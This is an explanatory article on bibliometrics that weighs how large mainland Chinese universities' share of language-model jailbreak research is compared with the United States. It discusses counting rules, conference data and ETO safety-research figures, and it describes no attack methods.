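# Chinese universities' share of research on language-model jailbreaks

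## What is being counted, and the ways to count it

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output it was trained to refuse. Since 2023, researchers have written many papers on jailbreaks, and a good number of those researchers work at universities in mainland China. People disagree about how large the Chinese universities' share is, partly because they count different papers or count them in different ways.

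### Jailbreak papers and red-teaming papers

A jailbreak paper here is one whose main subject is jailbreaks. It may find new ones, measure how often they succeed, explain why a model's training fails to stop them, or propose a defence. Some people would count only papers on attacks. That gives a smaller number and could also change the ranking of countries, since they may divide their effort between attack and defence differently.

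Definitions vary slightly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts meant to get past safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content. This is broader than the definition above because it includes image generators and safeguards outside the model, such as filters, but narrower because it covers only harmful content, while developers also train models to refuse things that are not especially harmful.

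Red-teaming means deliberately testing a model for harmful or unsafe behaviour, and either people or programs can do it. Most searches for jailbreaks are red-teaming, so the two literatures overlap heavily, but neither contains the other. Researchers may also red-team a model to find private data that it repeats from its training text, or biased answers to ordinary questions, where there is no refusal to get past. Conversely, a study of a model's internals to explain why a known jailbreak works is jailbreak research but not red-teaming. Anyone counting papers has to decide whether to include one group, the other, or both.

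### Three kinds of venue

Computer scientists publish much of their work at large annual conferences, and three research communities have a claim on this subject.

Researchers in three fields study jailbreaks. Models learn to refuse requests during training, so a failure to refuse is a machine-learning problem. The main machine-learning conferences are ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). The input is usually text, so researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, also study jailbreaks. They meet at ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics), NAACL (the conference of its North American chapter) and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing).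 In computer security, a person who tries to make a system do what its owner has forbidden is an attacker, so security researchers study jailbreaks too. The leading security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, ACM CCS (the Conference on Computer and Communications Security), IEEE S&P (the Symposium on Security and Privacy) and NDSS (the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium).

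The three communities file the work under different headings. ICLR's 2027 call for papers has no heading for jailbreaks; the nearest is "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". ACL's 2026 *Main Conference* call had the topic "Safety and Alignment in LLMs". ACL and its sister conferences also share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which uses a finer list of keywords. *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) puts "red teaming" under language modelling and adversarial attacks under interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Searching under one heading would therefore miss some papers even within a single conference.

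USENIX Security considers papers on jailbreaks, but its guidance for authors asks each one to set out a threat model: who the attacker is, which part of the system is exposed, and how general and practical the attack would be. Its 2027 call for papers repeats that the conference is a systems security venue and that machine-learning papers must matter to that wider community. The IEEE call for its 2026 symposium is more open and welcomes work on any aspect of security or privacy, including attacks that bring new insights. The same experiment would be written up rather differently for ICLR and for USENIX Security, and which version researchers write probably depends on their department.

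Language-model research in general is spread across many more venues than these ten conferences. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024.

### A share is one number over another

A share is the credit that goes to mainland Chinese universities divided by the total they are measured against. A change in that total is easy to overlook, and it can produce two different percentages that are both correct. In a retrospective on its reviewing, ICLR (2026) reported that it had accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, an acceptance rate of 27.4%. Authors withdrew about 5,000 of those submissions and the organisers turned away several hundred more for breaking the rules, so only 13,763 received a decision. As a share of those, the accepted papers make up 38.9%.

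The numerator and denominator of a share of jailbreak papers depend on five choices. The first is topic, as above. A count can cover jailbreaks only, jailbreaks and red-teaming, or everything labelled AI safety. The second is venue. Even "papers at ACL" is ambiguous, because ACL automatically considers papers that miss the main conference for a companion publication called Findings, which a count may include or leave out.

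The choice of years matters more here than in most fields because the subject is so young. One of the most useful data sets, the *AI safety* page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers 2019 to 2024, and four of those six years came before the growth of jailbreak research. Over the same span, China's output of safety articles grew by 365% and that of the United States by 66%, so China's share for the whole period must be lower than its share at the end. Extending the count to the latest possible date does not fully solve this, because publication databases take time to catch up. In its *Documentation* for the Map of Science, a related tool, ETO advises caution about the most recent one or two years for this reason.

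Readers are least likely to notice how a count treats papers with no known affiliation. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 papers, of which 300 name a mainland university and 200 have no recorded institution. The share is 30% if the 200 stay in the denominator and 37.5% if they are removed. ETO seems to leave them in. It notes that some articles lack the information, and the shares of its ten leading countries add up to only about 57%, even though a paper with authors in two countries counts for both. Reaching 100% would take about 25 more countries with as many articles as Japan, which ranks tenth with 931, so many articles probably have no country recorded.

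Missing affiliations may not be spread evenly across countries. If they are, every country's share is too low by the same proportion and the order of countries does not change. In an earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO warned that missing affiliations and its omission of articles with no English title or abstract could affect the numbers for Chinese authors in particular.

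### Who gets the credit

The remaining choice is the credit rule, which determines how to credit a paper whose authors work at different institutions. All the common rules go by where authors work rather than where they come from. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, links authors to the country of the institution where they worked when the article was published. A doctoral student from Beijing at a university in Pittsburgh therefore adds to the American total.

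Whole counting, the simplest rule, counts a paper once for every country or institution that appears on it. In bibliometrics, the measurement of research through its publications, it is also called full counting. Our World in Data and ETO both count this way. Because one paper can count several times, the countries' totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world, and shares of 45% for one country and 40% for another may include some of the same papers. Ludo Waltman's *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) mentions this multiple counting as a common criticism, along with the argument that whole counts measure participation and fractional counts measure contribution.

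Two other rules credit the whole paper to one author's institution. First-author counting uses the first author's affiliation, on the theory that the first author usually did the most work. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, point out that this theory fails in fields that list authors alphabetically. Corresponding-author counting uses the affiliation of the author named as the paper's contact, who is often the senior researcher.

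Fractional counting divides the credit for one paper into parts that add up to one. The credit can be divided by institution or by author, and the results can differ greatly. Waltman and van Eck give the example of a paper with ten authors, nine at one institution and one at another. Dividing the credit equally between institutions gives each 0.5. Dividing it equally between authors gives the institutions 0.9 and 0.1, which in most such cases surely reflects more accurately who did the work. For that reason, Waltman and van Eck generally prefer dividing by author, or by the addresses listed on the paper, to dividing by institution.

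Institution fractions also depend on how names are grouped. If a paper lists both "Leiden University" and "Leiden University Medical Center", the person counting has to decide whether to treat them as one institution or two, which changes the fraction for every other institution on the paper.

Author-fractional credit for mainland universities has a simple formula. Take a paper with *n* authors. Author *i* lists *a<sub>i</sub>* affiliations, of which *m<sub>i</sub>* are mainland Chinese universities, meaning degree-granting institutions in mainland China. The credit is then

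$$
C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{a_i}
$$

Each author gets a fraction, which is the proportion of their affiliations that are mainland universities. A paper's *C* is the average of its authors' fractions. The share is the sum of *C* over all the papers in the pool, divided by the number of papers.

A hypothetical paper with four authors shows how much results can differ between counting rules. The first author works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The second is affiliated with both Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that does not count as a university here. The third works at a university in Singapore. The fourth, the corresponding author, works at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

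| Rule | Mainland universities | Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 |
| First-author counting | 1 | 0 |
| Corresponding-author counting | 0 | 1 |
| Author fractions | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Institution fractions | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the author fraction, the first author contributes 1, the second contributes ½ because one of their two affiliations is a mainland university, and the other two contribute 0. The total is 1.5, which divided by four authors gives 0.375. The institution fraction is 0.25, because one of the four institutions named on the paper is a mainland university. Tsinghua counts once, however many of its people are on the paper.

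On this one paper, mainland universities are ahead of Carnegie Mellon under two of the rules, level with it under two, and behind it under one. A large pool of papers will average out some of these differences. But if Chinese first authors often write with American senior authors, or the reverse, the choice of rule will push the total in the same direction every time.

The denominator has to match the counting rule. If the pool contained only this paper, mainland universities would appear on 100% of the papers but have 25% of the institution appearances, where an institution appearance is one institution named on one paper. Either figure could appear in a headline as their "share".

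Affiliations can come from a paper's title block, the lines under the authors' names, or from the authors' profiles on OpenReview, the website through which several of these conferences take submissions. A profile can change after the paper is finished. If the invented paper's first author leaves Tsinghua for a company and updates the profile, mainland universities get 0.125 by author fractions in a count from profiles but 0.375 in a count from title blocks. AI World's analysis of NeurIPS 2025 used OpenReview registrations. Its *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) used the affiliations printed in the papers, a method AI World calls more robust.

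Bibliometrics has no agreed rule for choosing a counting method. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, identified 32 methods, only three of which appeared in four or more research evaluations. Many studies do not explain their choice. Gauffriau had earlier examined a sample of 99 bibliometric studies, and in two thirds of them the counting method could affect the results.

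### Two answers

Nobody appears to have published a count of jailbreak papers by country, so the evidence on Chinese universities' share is mostly indirect. One view is that mainland Chinese universities now produce the most jailbreak papers. It draws on conference-wide figures, which cover every subject in machine learning, like those Xin reported for ICLR 2026 in *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*. Mainland China had about 44% of the total for the fifty institutions that contributed most, and the United States had about 32%. The other view is that the United States still leads in safety research. It draws on figures like ETO's, which cover all of AI safety. In that data, 21% of articles from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation.

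## The case that mainland Chinese universities produce the most

Jailbreak papers come from researchers in machine learning, language processing and computer security. On most recent counts, China produces more research than any other country in the first two fields, and as much as the United States or slightly more in security. Mainland universities do most of China's work in these fields, so if their interest in jailbreaks is typical, they should also produce the most jailbreak papers.

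Most of this indirect evidence compares countries, so the Chinese totals include companies and government institutes as well as universities.

### ICLR 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from ICLR 2026, held in April. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 5,357 accepted papers, two more than the conference's earlier retrospective did.

Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, worked out which institutions those papers came from, and his analysis went viral. Xin reported that Tsinghua University had the most papers, with 332, followed by three other mainland universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the American institutions, each with roughly half as many papers as Tsinghua.

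Tsinghua's count of 332 includes every accepted paper that names the university, about 6% of the total, and many of those must name other institutions as well. The better-known figures, 44% for mainland China and 32% for the United States, come from adding up the paper counts of the 50 institutions with the most papers and dividing that sum by country. A paper from Tsinghua and Stanford adds one to each country's total, while a paper from two small universities outside the top 50 is left out. The 44% is therefore a share of institution appearances among the top 50, not of all papers at the conference. This method favors a country whose papers come from a few very large universities over one with the same number of papers spread across many small departments.

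AI World analysed the same conference separately and seems to have counted institutions of every size. China had about 40% of the author affiliations on posters, which make up nearly all of the accepted papers, and the United States had about 30%. (The order was the reverse for the small group of oral papers.)

Two Chinese summaries that evidently draw on AI World's data turned this into a much larger claim. *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026*, from the AI developer community SuanNi, and *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, from Data Party THU, part of a research centre at Tsinghua, both credit China with "5,000 papers". That would be 93% of the 5,357 accepted papers. SuanNi also credits the United States with 3,785 papers, Europe with 1,594 and the rest of the world with 2,192, which with China's 5,000 makes 12,571. A paper with authors in two regions would count twice, but for these to be numbers of papers,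 the average paper would need authors in more than two of the four regions, which is hard to believe.

The totals make sense as institution appearances, at about 2.3 institutions per paper. AI World's own pages support this reading. Its ICLR story gives only percentages, but SuanNi's totals reproduce them. Leaving out oral papers, China has 4,842 of 12,022 appearances (40%) and the United States has 3,563 (30%). A few months earlier, in AI World's analysis of the NeurIPS conference, *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) explained that their chart shows "unique active affiliations per paper".

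The proportion of papers with a Chinese author could therefore be quite a bit higher than China's 40%. If the papers that involve China list two Chinese institutions on average, the 5,000 appearances come from 2,500 papers, or 47% of the conference's papers. With an average of 1.5, they come from about 3,300 papers, or 62%.

SuanNi divides the Chinese total into 3,754 appearances by universities and research institutes and 1,246 by companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The universities and institutes account for 30% of all appearances at the conference, almost exactly the same share as all American institutions combined, including Microsoft and Meta. This is probably the most favourable comparison for mainland universities, and it slightly overstates their share because the 3,754 include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body with 206 papers. The figure may also include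 universities in Hong Kong, since Data Party THU lists the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology among the Chinese institutions. If it does, the lead of mainland universities over American universities alone could be small.

*Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026) instead ranks the United States first and China second. Sallan counted each country once per paper, using the conference papers listed in Scopus, a commercial database of publications. However, Scopus held only 504 of the 3,704 papers accepted that year, and Sallan does not explain why it held those and not the rest. That sample would be large enough to rank two countries that were far apart if Scopus had added papers in no particular order, but the ranking might be unreliable if it had added them in batches, such as by subject.

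Sallan also points out a weakness in Lopushanskyy's data. Some authors list only "Department of Computer Science" as their affiliation, and many of these affiliations ended up under "Other". This could shift the country shares somewhat, but it probably does not affect the large universities much, because Lopushanskyy counts 332 Tsinghua papers and AI World counts 331.

### Language processing

The gap looks much wider in language processing. According to figures for ACL 2025 on the website CSPaper, 51.0% of the authors were in China and 18.6% in the United States. South Korea came third with 3.4%. These figures count authors, about 20,000 in all, so a paper with ten authors counts twice as much as one with five. That could favour China if Chinese teams are larger. But the shares are similar for first authors, of whom each paper normally has one, with 51.3% in China and 14.0% in the United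 States.

In 2024, the two countries were almost level on first authors, with China slightly ahead at 30.5% to 29.5%. China's share then rose by 21 percentage points in one year, which is a very large change for a conference of this size. CSPaper treats the rise as a sharp continuation of an existing trend, but part of it may come from a change in how the organisers collected or counted affiliations. If the 2025 figure is unreliable, China still leads on the 2024 one.

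Most jailbreaks are text, so ACL matters more to this question than its size suggests. If much of the jailbreak literature appears at ACL and its sister conferences, China's share of that literature could be higher than its 40% share at ICLR.

### AI publications as a whole

Publication databases cover far more work than conference figures, which are limited to one event in one year, but much of that work has little to do with language models.

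Mainland China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 20.6% in 2020 and 35.9% in 2025, according to Hung (2025), *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*. The American share fell from 27.6% to 18.5% and then 12.0% in the same years. The study used OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, divided the credit for each paper among its authors, and counted Hong Kong and Macau separately from China.

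Hung finds that China has three times the American share even with fractional counting, so its lead does not come from papers in which it had only a minor part. Most of that lead opened up after 2020, when the two countries were only about two points apart. China's share rose from 29.6% in 2023 to 33.1% in 2024 and 35.9% in 2025, so its lead has been largest in the years when people have written jailbreak papers.

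Hung found that China has recently also had the largest share of high-impact publications, meaning those in roughly the top quarter by citations per year. This counts against some people's suspicion that the extra Chinese papers are mostly ones that nobody reads, but the definition of high impact is generous, and a stricter one might give a different answer.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives much lower shares for 2024: 17.8% for China, 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States. Most of the difference arises because Stanford HAI's total includes papers with no known country, which make up 39.3% of it. Without them, China has about 29% and the United States about 12%. China's 29% is fairly close to Hung's 33% for the same year, although Stanford HAI covers only publications in English and uses whole counting.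 Both studies use OpenAlex, so they are not independent. Hung notes that OpenAlex has affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications, and any bias in which papers lack them would affect both results.

Stanford HAI also breaks the publications down by sector, with universities producing about 55% of China's and 51% of America's among papers whose affiliation is known. Restricting the comparison to universities would therefore leave the ratio between the countries about the same. The countries differ more in who produces the rest. Government bodies produce a quarter of all China's AI publications, while companies produce a quarter of America's.

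### Security

The evidence from computer security is weaker. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* covers about 210,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 20% had an author in China and 17% had one in the United States. Eight of the ten organisations with the most articles are Chinese, but even the largest producer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had only 2,257 articles, about 1% of the total. A top-ten list mostly reflects which countries have very large institutions. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the United States was ahead, with 31% to China's 25%.

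ETO also tracks articles that concern both AI and cybersecurity, a narrower category that is closer to jailbreaks. From 2019 to 2024, it found 10,367 articles with an author in China (19% of the total), 9,444 with one in the United States (17%) and 9,181 with one in India (17%). China and the United States are practically tied in highly cited articles, with 1,351 and 1,332. Six of the ten organisations with the most articles are mainland universities, including Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Xidian, and none of the ten is American.

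The six-year totals don't fully reflect China's recent growth. Its annual output in this area rose by 332% between 2019 and 2024, while America's rose by 118%. If both grew at a steady rate, China would have published about 3,200 of these articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,200. But the same calculation gives India, whose output grew by 518%, about as many as China. India's articles receive far fewer citations on average, and India seems unlikely to rival China in jailbreak papers as well. A lead in this sort of data evidently does not guarantee a lead in work on language models.

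Neither set of articles is limited to the selective conferences where security researchers would most like to publish a jailbreak paper. *System Security Circus* (2022), from the French engineering school EURECOM, tracks 5,648 papers at such conferences. American institutions took all ten of the top places in every five-year window ending between 2000 and 2014, but held only half by 2022. Tsinghua had the third-most papers that year, after CISPA in Germany and ETH Zurich in Switzerland. So at least one mainland university was among the top publishers at these conferences before jailbreak research began, but that falls well short of showing that mainland universities as a group produce the most papers.

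### From a whole field to one topic

Even if China produces 40% of machine-learning research, its share of jailbreak papers could be different, because its researchers may study jailbreaks more or less often than other researchers do.

For example, suppose a conference has 1,000 institution appearances, 400 of them Chinese, and 5% of the 600 non-Chinese appearances (30) are on jailbreak papers. If the Chinese rate is also 5%, 20 Chinese appearances are on jailbreak papers, and China's share of the topic is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If the Chinese rate is 2.5%, the share falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%. If it is 10%, the share rises to 40 out of 70, or 57%.

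In general, let *s* be a country's share of the whole field, and let *k* be the rate at which its researchers choose the topic, divided by the rate for everyone else. Its share of the topic is then

$$
T = \frac{sk}{sk + (1 - s)}
$$

For a country with 40% of the field, this gives:

| Rate of choosing the topic, relative to everyone else (*k*) | Share of the topic |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
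| 1 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 57% |

None of these rates is implausible. Researchers in different countries have different funders, supervisors and job prospects, so a twofold difference in how often they study a small topic would not be surprising.

However, China could fall below 40% and still be the largest producer, as long as it stayed ahead of the United States. The United States had 3,785 appearances at ICLR, about 0.76 times China's 5,000. By that measure of the field, Chinese researchers could choose jailbreaks at about 0.76 times the American rate, or almost a quarter less often, and still produce as much.

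| Field | China | United States | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, all institutions | 40% | 30% | 0.76 |
| ICLR 2026, top 50 institutions | 44% | 32% | 0.73 |
| ACL 2025, authors | 51.0% | 18.6% | 0.36 |
| AI publications, 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% | 0.33 |
| Cybersecurity articles, 2017–2022 | 20% | 17% | 0.85 |
| AI and cybersecurity articles, 2019–2024 | 19% | 17% | 0.91 |

The percentages in different rows have different units, so they should not be averaged. The break-even rates in the last column are comparable across rows, and they vary widely. In language processing, China would still lead if its researchers worked on jailbreaks at little more than a third of the American rate. In security, a rate slightly below the American one would put the United States first. The inference is therefore strongest if most jailbreak papers come from language processing, and weakest if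 most come from security. Mainland universities alone would need a higher rate than the table shows, because the Chinese totals include companies and state institutes.

There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction, though they haven't been quantified. Testing a finished model costs much less than training one, which suits university groups without much computing power, and China has a great many such groups. But several of the companies whose models people most want to test are American, as are many of the organisations that fund safety research.

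The closest thing to a direct check suggests that these rates can differ widely. Stanford HAI counted papers on responsible AI, which includes security, fairness, privacy and explainability, at six AI conferences. It found 322 from China and 788 from the United States in 2024, then 812 and 394 in 2025. On Hung's figures, China's share of all AI publications rose by less than three percentage points between those two years, so growth in the field as a whole cannot explain the reversal. Either researchers changed topics very quickly or the way Stanford HAI found and credited papers changed.

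## The case that the United States still leads in safety research

The United States moves ahead of China when safety research is counted separately. From 2019 to 2024, ETO found 11,829 AI safety articles with an author at an American organisation (21% of the total) and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one (12%). The American lead is proportionally about the same among the most-cited 10% of each year's articles, with 1,643 (30%) against 916 (16%).

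The database doesn't seem to favour American work. ETO's pages on AI as a whole, large language models and adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to make a model fail) use the same collection of articles, and China is ahead on all three.

| Topic, 2019–2024 | US articles | Chinese articles | US highly cited | Chinese highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 11,829 (21%) | 6,772 (12%) | 1,643 (30%) | 916 (16%) |
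| Adversarial machine learning | 6,064 (18%) | 8,984 (27%) | 854 (26%) | 1,084 (32%) |
| Large language models | 19,925 (15%) | 37,377 (29%) | 2,837 (22%) | 3,128 (24%) |
| All AI | 261,681 (14%) | 459,932 (25%) | 43,026 (24%) | 59,577 (33%) |

Safety articles make up 4.5% of America's AI articles, three times their 1.5% share of China's. The gap also appeared in an earlier version of the same data, for which Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported 5% for the United States and 1% for China.

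The best argument against inferring China's share of jailbreak papers from its share of AI research is that Chinese AI researchers choose safety less often than American ones do. China publishes so many more AI articles that it would match the United States in safety research if its researchers chose the subject at 57% of the American rate, but they choose it at 33% of that rate.

American companies such as Google and Microsoft publish a good deal of safety research, but they don't account for the lead. Excluding all articles by the six American and three Chinese companies among ETO's ten most active lowers the American-to-Chinese ratio only from 1.75 to about 1.64.

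### How ETO picks out safety articles

ETO defines AI safety research as research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few harmful side effects in real use. The definition, which ETO calls "broad by design", covers robustness to malicious or unfamiliar inputs, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, testing, bias, fairness, explainability and the design of systems that work well with people. It excludes most research on privacy and much research on public policy.

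ETO's definition of safety research covers malicious inputs, so it includes jailbreak papers. But it also includes papers on topics such as bias in credit-scoring systems, and ETO does not report how many of its safety articles concern jailbreaks.

ETO used a statistical model to select the articles. Its staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. This was hard to judge. Other researchers who independently marked 256 of the articles agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords or particular years, and used them to put rough labels on thousands more articles. It trained the model on the rough labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in the collection.

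In a test against the staff's judgements, 73.1% of the articles the model selected were about safety, and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles. So more than a quarter of the articles behind the headline figures may not be about safety.

Those mistakes could be making the American lead look smaller than it is. The shares imply about 56,000 safety articles. If 27% of them were ordinary AI articles, divided between the countries in the same proportions as AI research in general, removing them would take about 3,800 articles from China and 2,100 from the United States. The American lead would then grow to more than three to one. This is an extreme case, because the model is more likely to mislabel articles from a neighbouring subject as safety research than articles from a random one.

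The model may be especially likely to miss jailbreak papers. ETO seems to have built it for the launch of its Research Almanac in May 2023, and the ETO change log lists no later revision. If the keywords are that old, they predate most jailbreak papers. Under ETO's guidance, articles are also less likely to qualify if their case rests on better benchmark scores, as it often does in papers on new attacks.

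### Why the American share keeps falling

ETO has published these figures three times, the first time with its original analysis of safety research and the second with its *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| Years covered | Articles | US | China | US, highly cited | China, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
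| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The United States appears to have lost half its share, while China's stayed at 12%. The number of Chinese articles nearly doubled, from about 3,600 to 5,400 and then 6,772, but the total grew just as fast.

The American totals in the three editions are about 12,000, 13,500 and 11,829. The final drop can't reflect a real decline in research. The third edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019 by ETO's own figures, so the six-year total should have risen.

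The database changed between those two editions. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO removed articles from Web of Science, a commercial source, reducing its publications by about 7%. If the loss was as even across regions as ETO found, it would account for roughly 950 of the missing American articles. ETO also rebuilt its method for linking authors to organisations and countries, and it warns that some counts fell because the new method corrected old errors. Some articles in the earlier American totals probably had no American author, in which case the 40% and 30% were too high.

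The drop from 40% to 30% needs a different explanation, because the American count rose between the first two editions. The total grew by about 15,000 articles. The United States, China and Europe had about 70% of the articles in the first edition, but together they gained only about 5,700. Other countries are unlikely to have written all the rest, since even India, whose output grew fastest among the leading countries, has only 2,327 articles in the third edition. Many of the additional articles probably have no recorded country, which lowers every country's share. China's real share may therefore have been rising while its published share stayed flat.

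Some of the American decline is probably real. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which used first-edition data, put the American share of all AI articles at 18%. That share is now 14%, a fall of about a fifth, while the American share of safety articles has fallen by almost half. Problems that affect the whole database can't explain the difference unless they affect safety articles more than others. A simpler explanation is that American output grew slowly. It rose by only two thirds over the latest edition's six years, while safety research as a whole roughly quadrupled over the six years of each earlier edition.

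### Comparing the two countries directly

The ratio of American to Chinese articles does not depend on the total, which includes articles with no recorded country. The ratio was about 3.3 in the first edition, 2.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third.

However, the ratio is only right if affiliations are missing equally often for both countries. Let *m*<sub>US</sub> be the proportion of American articles with no recorded affiliation, and *m*<sub>CN</sub> the proportion of Chinese ones. Then

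$$
\text{observed ratio} = \text{true ratio} \times \frac{1 - m_{\text{US}}}{1 - m_{\text{CN}}}
$$

If the database lacks affiliations for the same share of American and Chinese articles, whether 20% or 50%, the observed ratio of 1.75 is correct. For the countries to actually be level, it would have to lack affiliations for, say, 30% of American articles and 60% of Chinese ones. An imbalance that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily turn a true ratio of 1.5 into 1.75. The database could also lack affiliations for a larger share of American articles than Chinese ones, in which case the real American lead would be larger.

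China's faster growth is a bigger problem for the American case. If both countries' output grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2024, with China's rising by 365% in total, the United States published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100, a ratio of 1.2. At the same rates, China would have moved slightly ahead in 2025. This projection is uncertain because the latest years in the database may be incomplete, but it fits Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI papers at six conferences, in which China overtook the United States in 2025.

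### Citations

American safety articles average 48.1 citations each and Chinese ones 35.5. Part of this gap arises because more of China's articles are recent and have had less time to be cited.

Comparing highly cited articles avoids this problem, because ETO picks the top tenth separately for each year. The two countries are almost equal, with 13.9% of American safety articles and 13.5% of Chinese ones in the top tenth. The United States has more highly cited safety articles because it has more safety articles. Its remaining advantage is at the very top, where the American articles average 235 citations and the Chinese ones 172.

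Research on language models better supports the view that the United States still leads. China has nearly twice as many articles on language models, but only about 10% more of the highly cited ones. Of the American articles, 14.2% are in the top tenth by citations, compared with 8.4% of the Chinese ones. If jailbreak papers follow this pattern, China could publish considerably more of them while the United States published about half of the two countries' highly cited ones.

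In AI as a whole, the American lead in citations has mostly gone. In ETO's first edition, the United States had 36% of highly cited AI articles and China had 31%. The shares are now 24% and 33%, although the rebuilt affiliation data must explain some of the change. Hung also put China ahead but counted roughly the top quarter of publications as highly cited, so ETO's result shows that China's lead holds under a stricter definition. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), of which ETO is part, found that China had matched the United States in the top 5% by 2019.

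The United States still narrowly leads China by one measure, citations of AI papers in top journals. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* puts the US share at 42.9% in 2024 and China's at 40.2%. Jailbreak researchers publish mostly at conferences, though, so this measure has little bearing on their work.

Researchers may cite a paper because it is good, but also because it supplies a convenient data set, comes from a famous laboratory or makes a mistake they want to correct. They also tend to cite people they know, which helps any country with a large research community. CSET found that China still lagged in citations from abroad, so some of its recent gains may reflect the size of its own research community.

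### Papers chosen for talks

Conference organisers also select papers for talks, before anyone has had time to cite them. At ICLR 2026, about 4% of papers earned a talk. AI World found that American institutions had about 40% of the affiliations on these papers and Chinese institutions about 30%, while Chinese institutions had the larger share on posters.

SuanNi counted 549 institution appearances on the conference's oral papers (those that earned a talk), 222 of them American and 158 Chinese. Oral papers accounted for 5.9% of all American appearances, almost twice the Chinese rate of 3.2%. But the gap of 64 appearances amounts to only about 25 papers, spread over every subject in machine learning, and it is unclear how many of them concern safety, let alone jailbreaks.

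AI World found a similar pattern at NeurIPS 2025, so the pattern is less likely to be a fluke. It also reports that two of the three papers honoured in ICLR's Outstanding Paper Awards came from American institutions and the third from Europe.

A few reviewers and organisers choose which papers are given as talks, based on what they think will interest the audience. They may be good judges of quality, but a paper that opens up a new question probably appeals to them more than a careful improvement on an existing method. Talks are therefore reasonable evidence of who writes the papers that the field's leading figures admire. They are almost no evidence of who writes the most papers, because 96% of papers are not chosen for talks.

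### Which field do jailbreaks resemble?

Jailbreak papers count as both safety research, in which the United States leads, and language-model research, in which China leads. Which country leads in jailbreak research depends on whether language-model researchers choose to study jailbreaks in the same way that AI researchers in general choose to study safety.

If Chinese researchers wrote about jailbreaks at 33% of the American rate, the United States would produce about 1.6 times as many jailbreak papers, even though China has 1.88 times as many language-model articles.

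Adversarial machine learning supports the opposite conclusion. It is much closer to jailbreak research than fairness or explainability is, and Chinese researchers choose it at 84% of the American rate. If the same ratio held for language models, China would produce about 1.6 times as many jailbreak papers as the United States. China's output in the field also grew by 105% between 2019 and 2024, while America's fell by 9%.

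The second comparison seems better for papers on attacks, which use many methods from adversarial machine learning. It is weaker for papers on why a model's training fails to stop jailbreaks, which have more in common with alignment research. ETO's adversarial machine learning category may also be rather loose. It contains 8,984 Chinese articles, while the AI safety category contains only 6,772. At least 2,200 Chinese articles on adversarial machine learning are therefore not in the safety count, even though the definition of safety includes adversarial inputs. Either the safety model misses a lot of this work or the adversarial category includes articles that have little to do with safety.

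Another common reply to the American case is that ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals it used to cover. The missing articles could matter a good deal for safety research in general, but probably not for jailbreak research, since the main conferences publish in English.

ETO's Map of Science, which groups articles by their citations and the similarity of their text, comes closer to the subject than any of these categories. One of its groups, "Security and Safety of Language Models", is among the 50 fastest-growing of roughly 92,000, according to ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*.

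ETO does not give China's share of articles in the language-model group. It did check eight large, fast-growing groups in AI and cybersecurity for those in which at least 10% of articles had a Chinese affiliation, and found three. Two concern federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays in many separate places, and ETO does not discuss the third. If the third is the language-model group, China's share of it is at least 10%. If not, the recorded share is below 10%, which would be surprising for a country with 19% of all articles on AI and cybersecurity and might mean only that many affiliations are missing.

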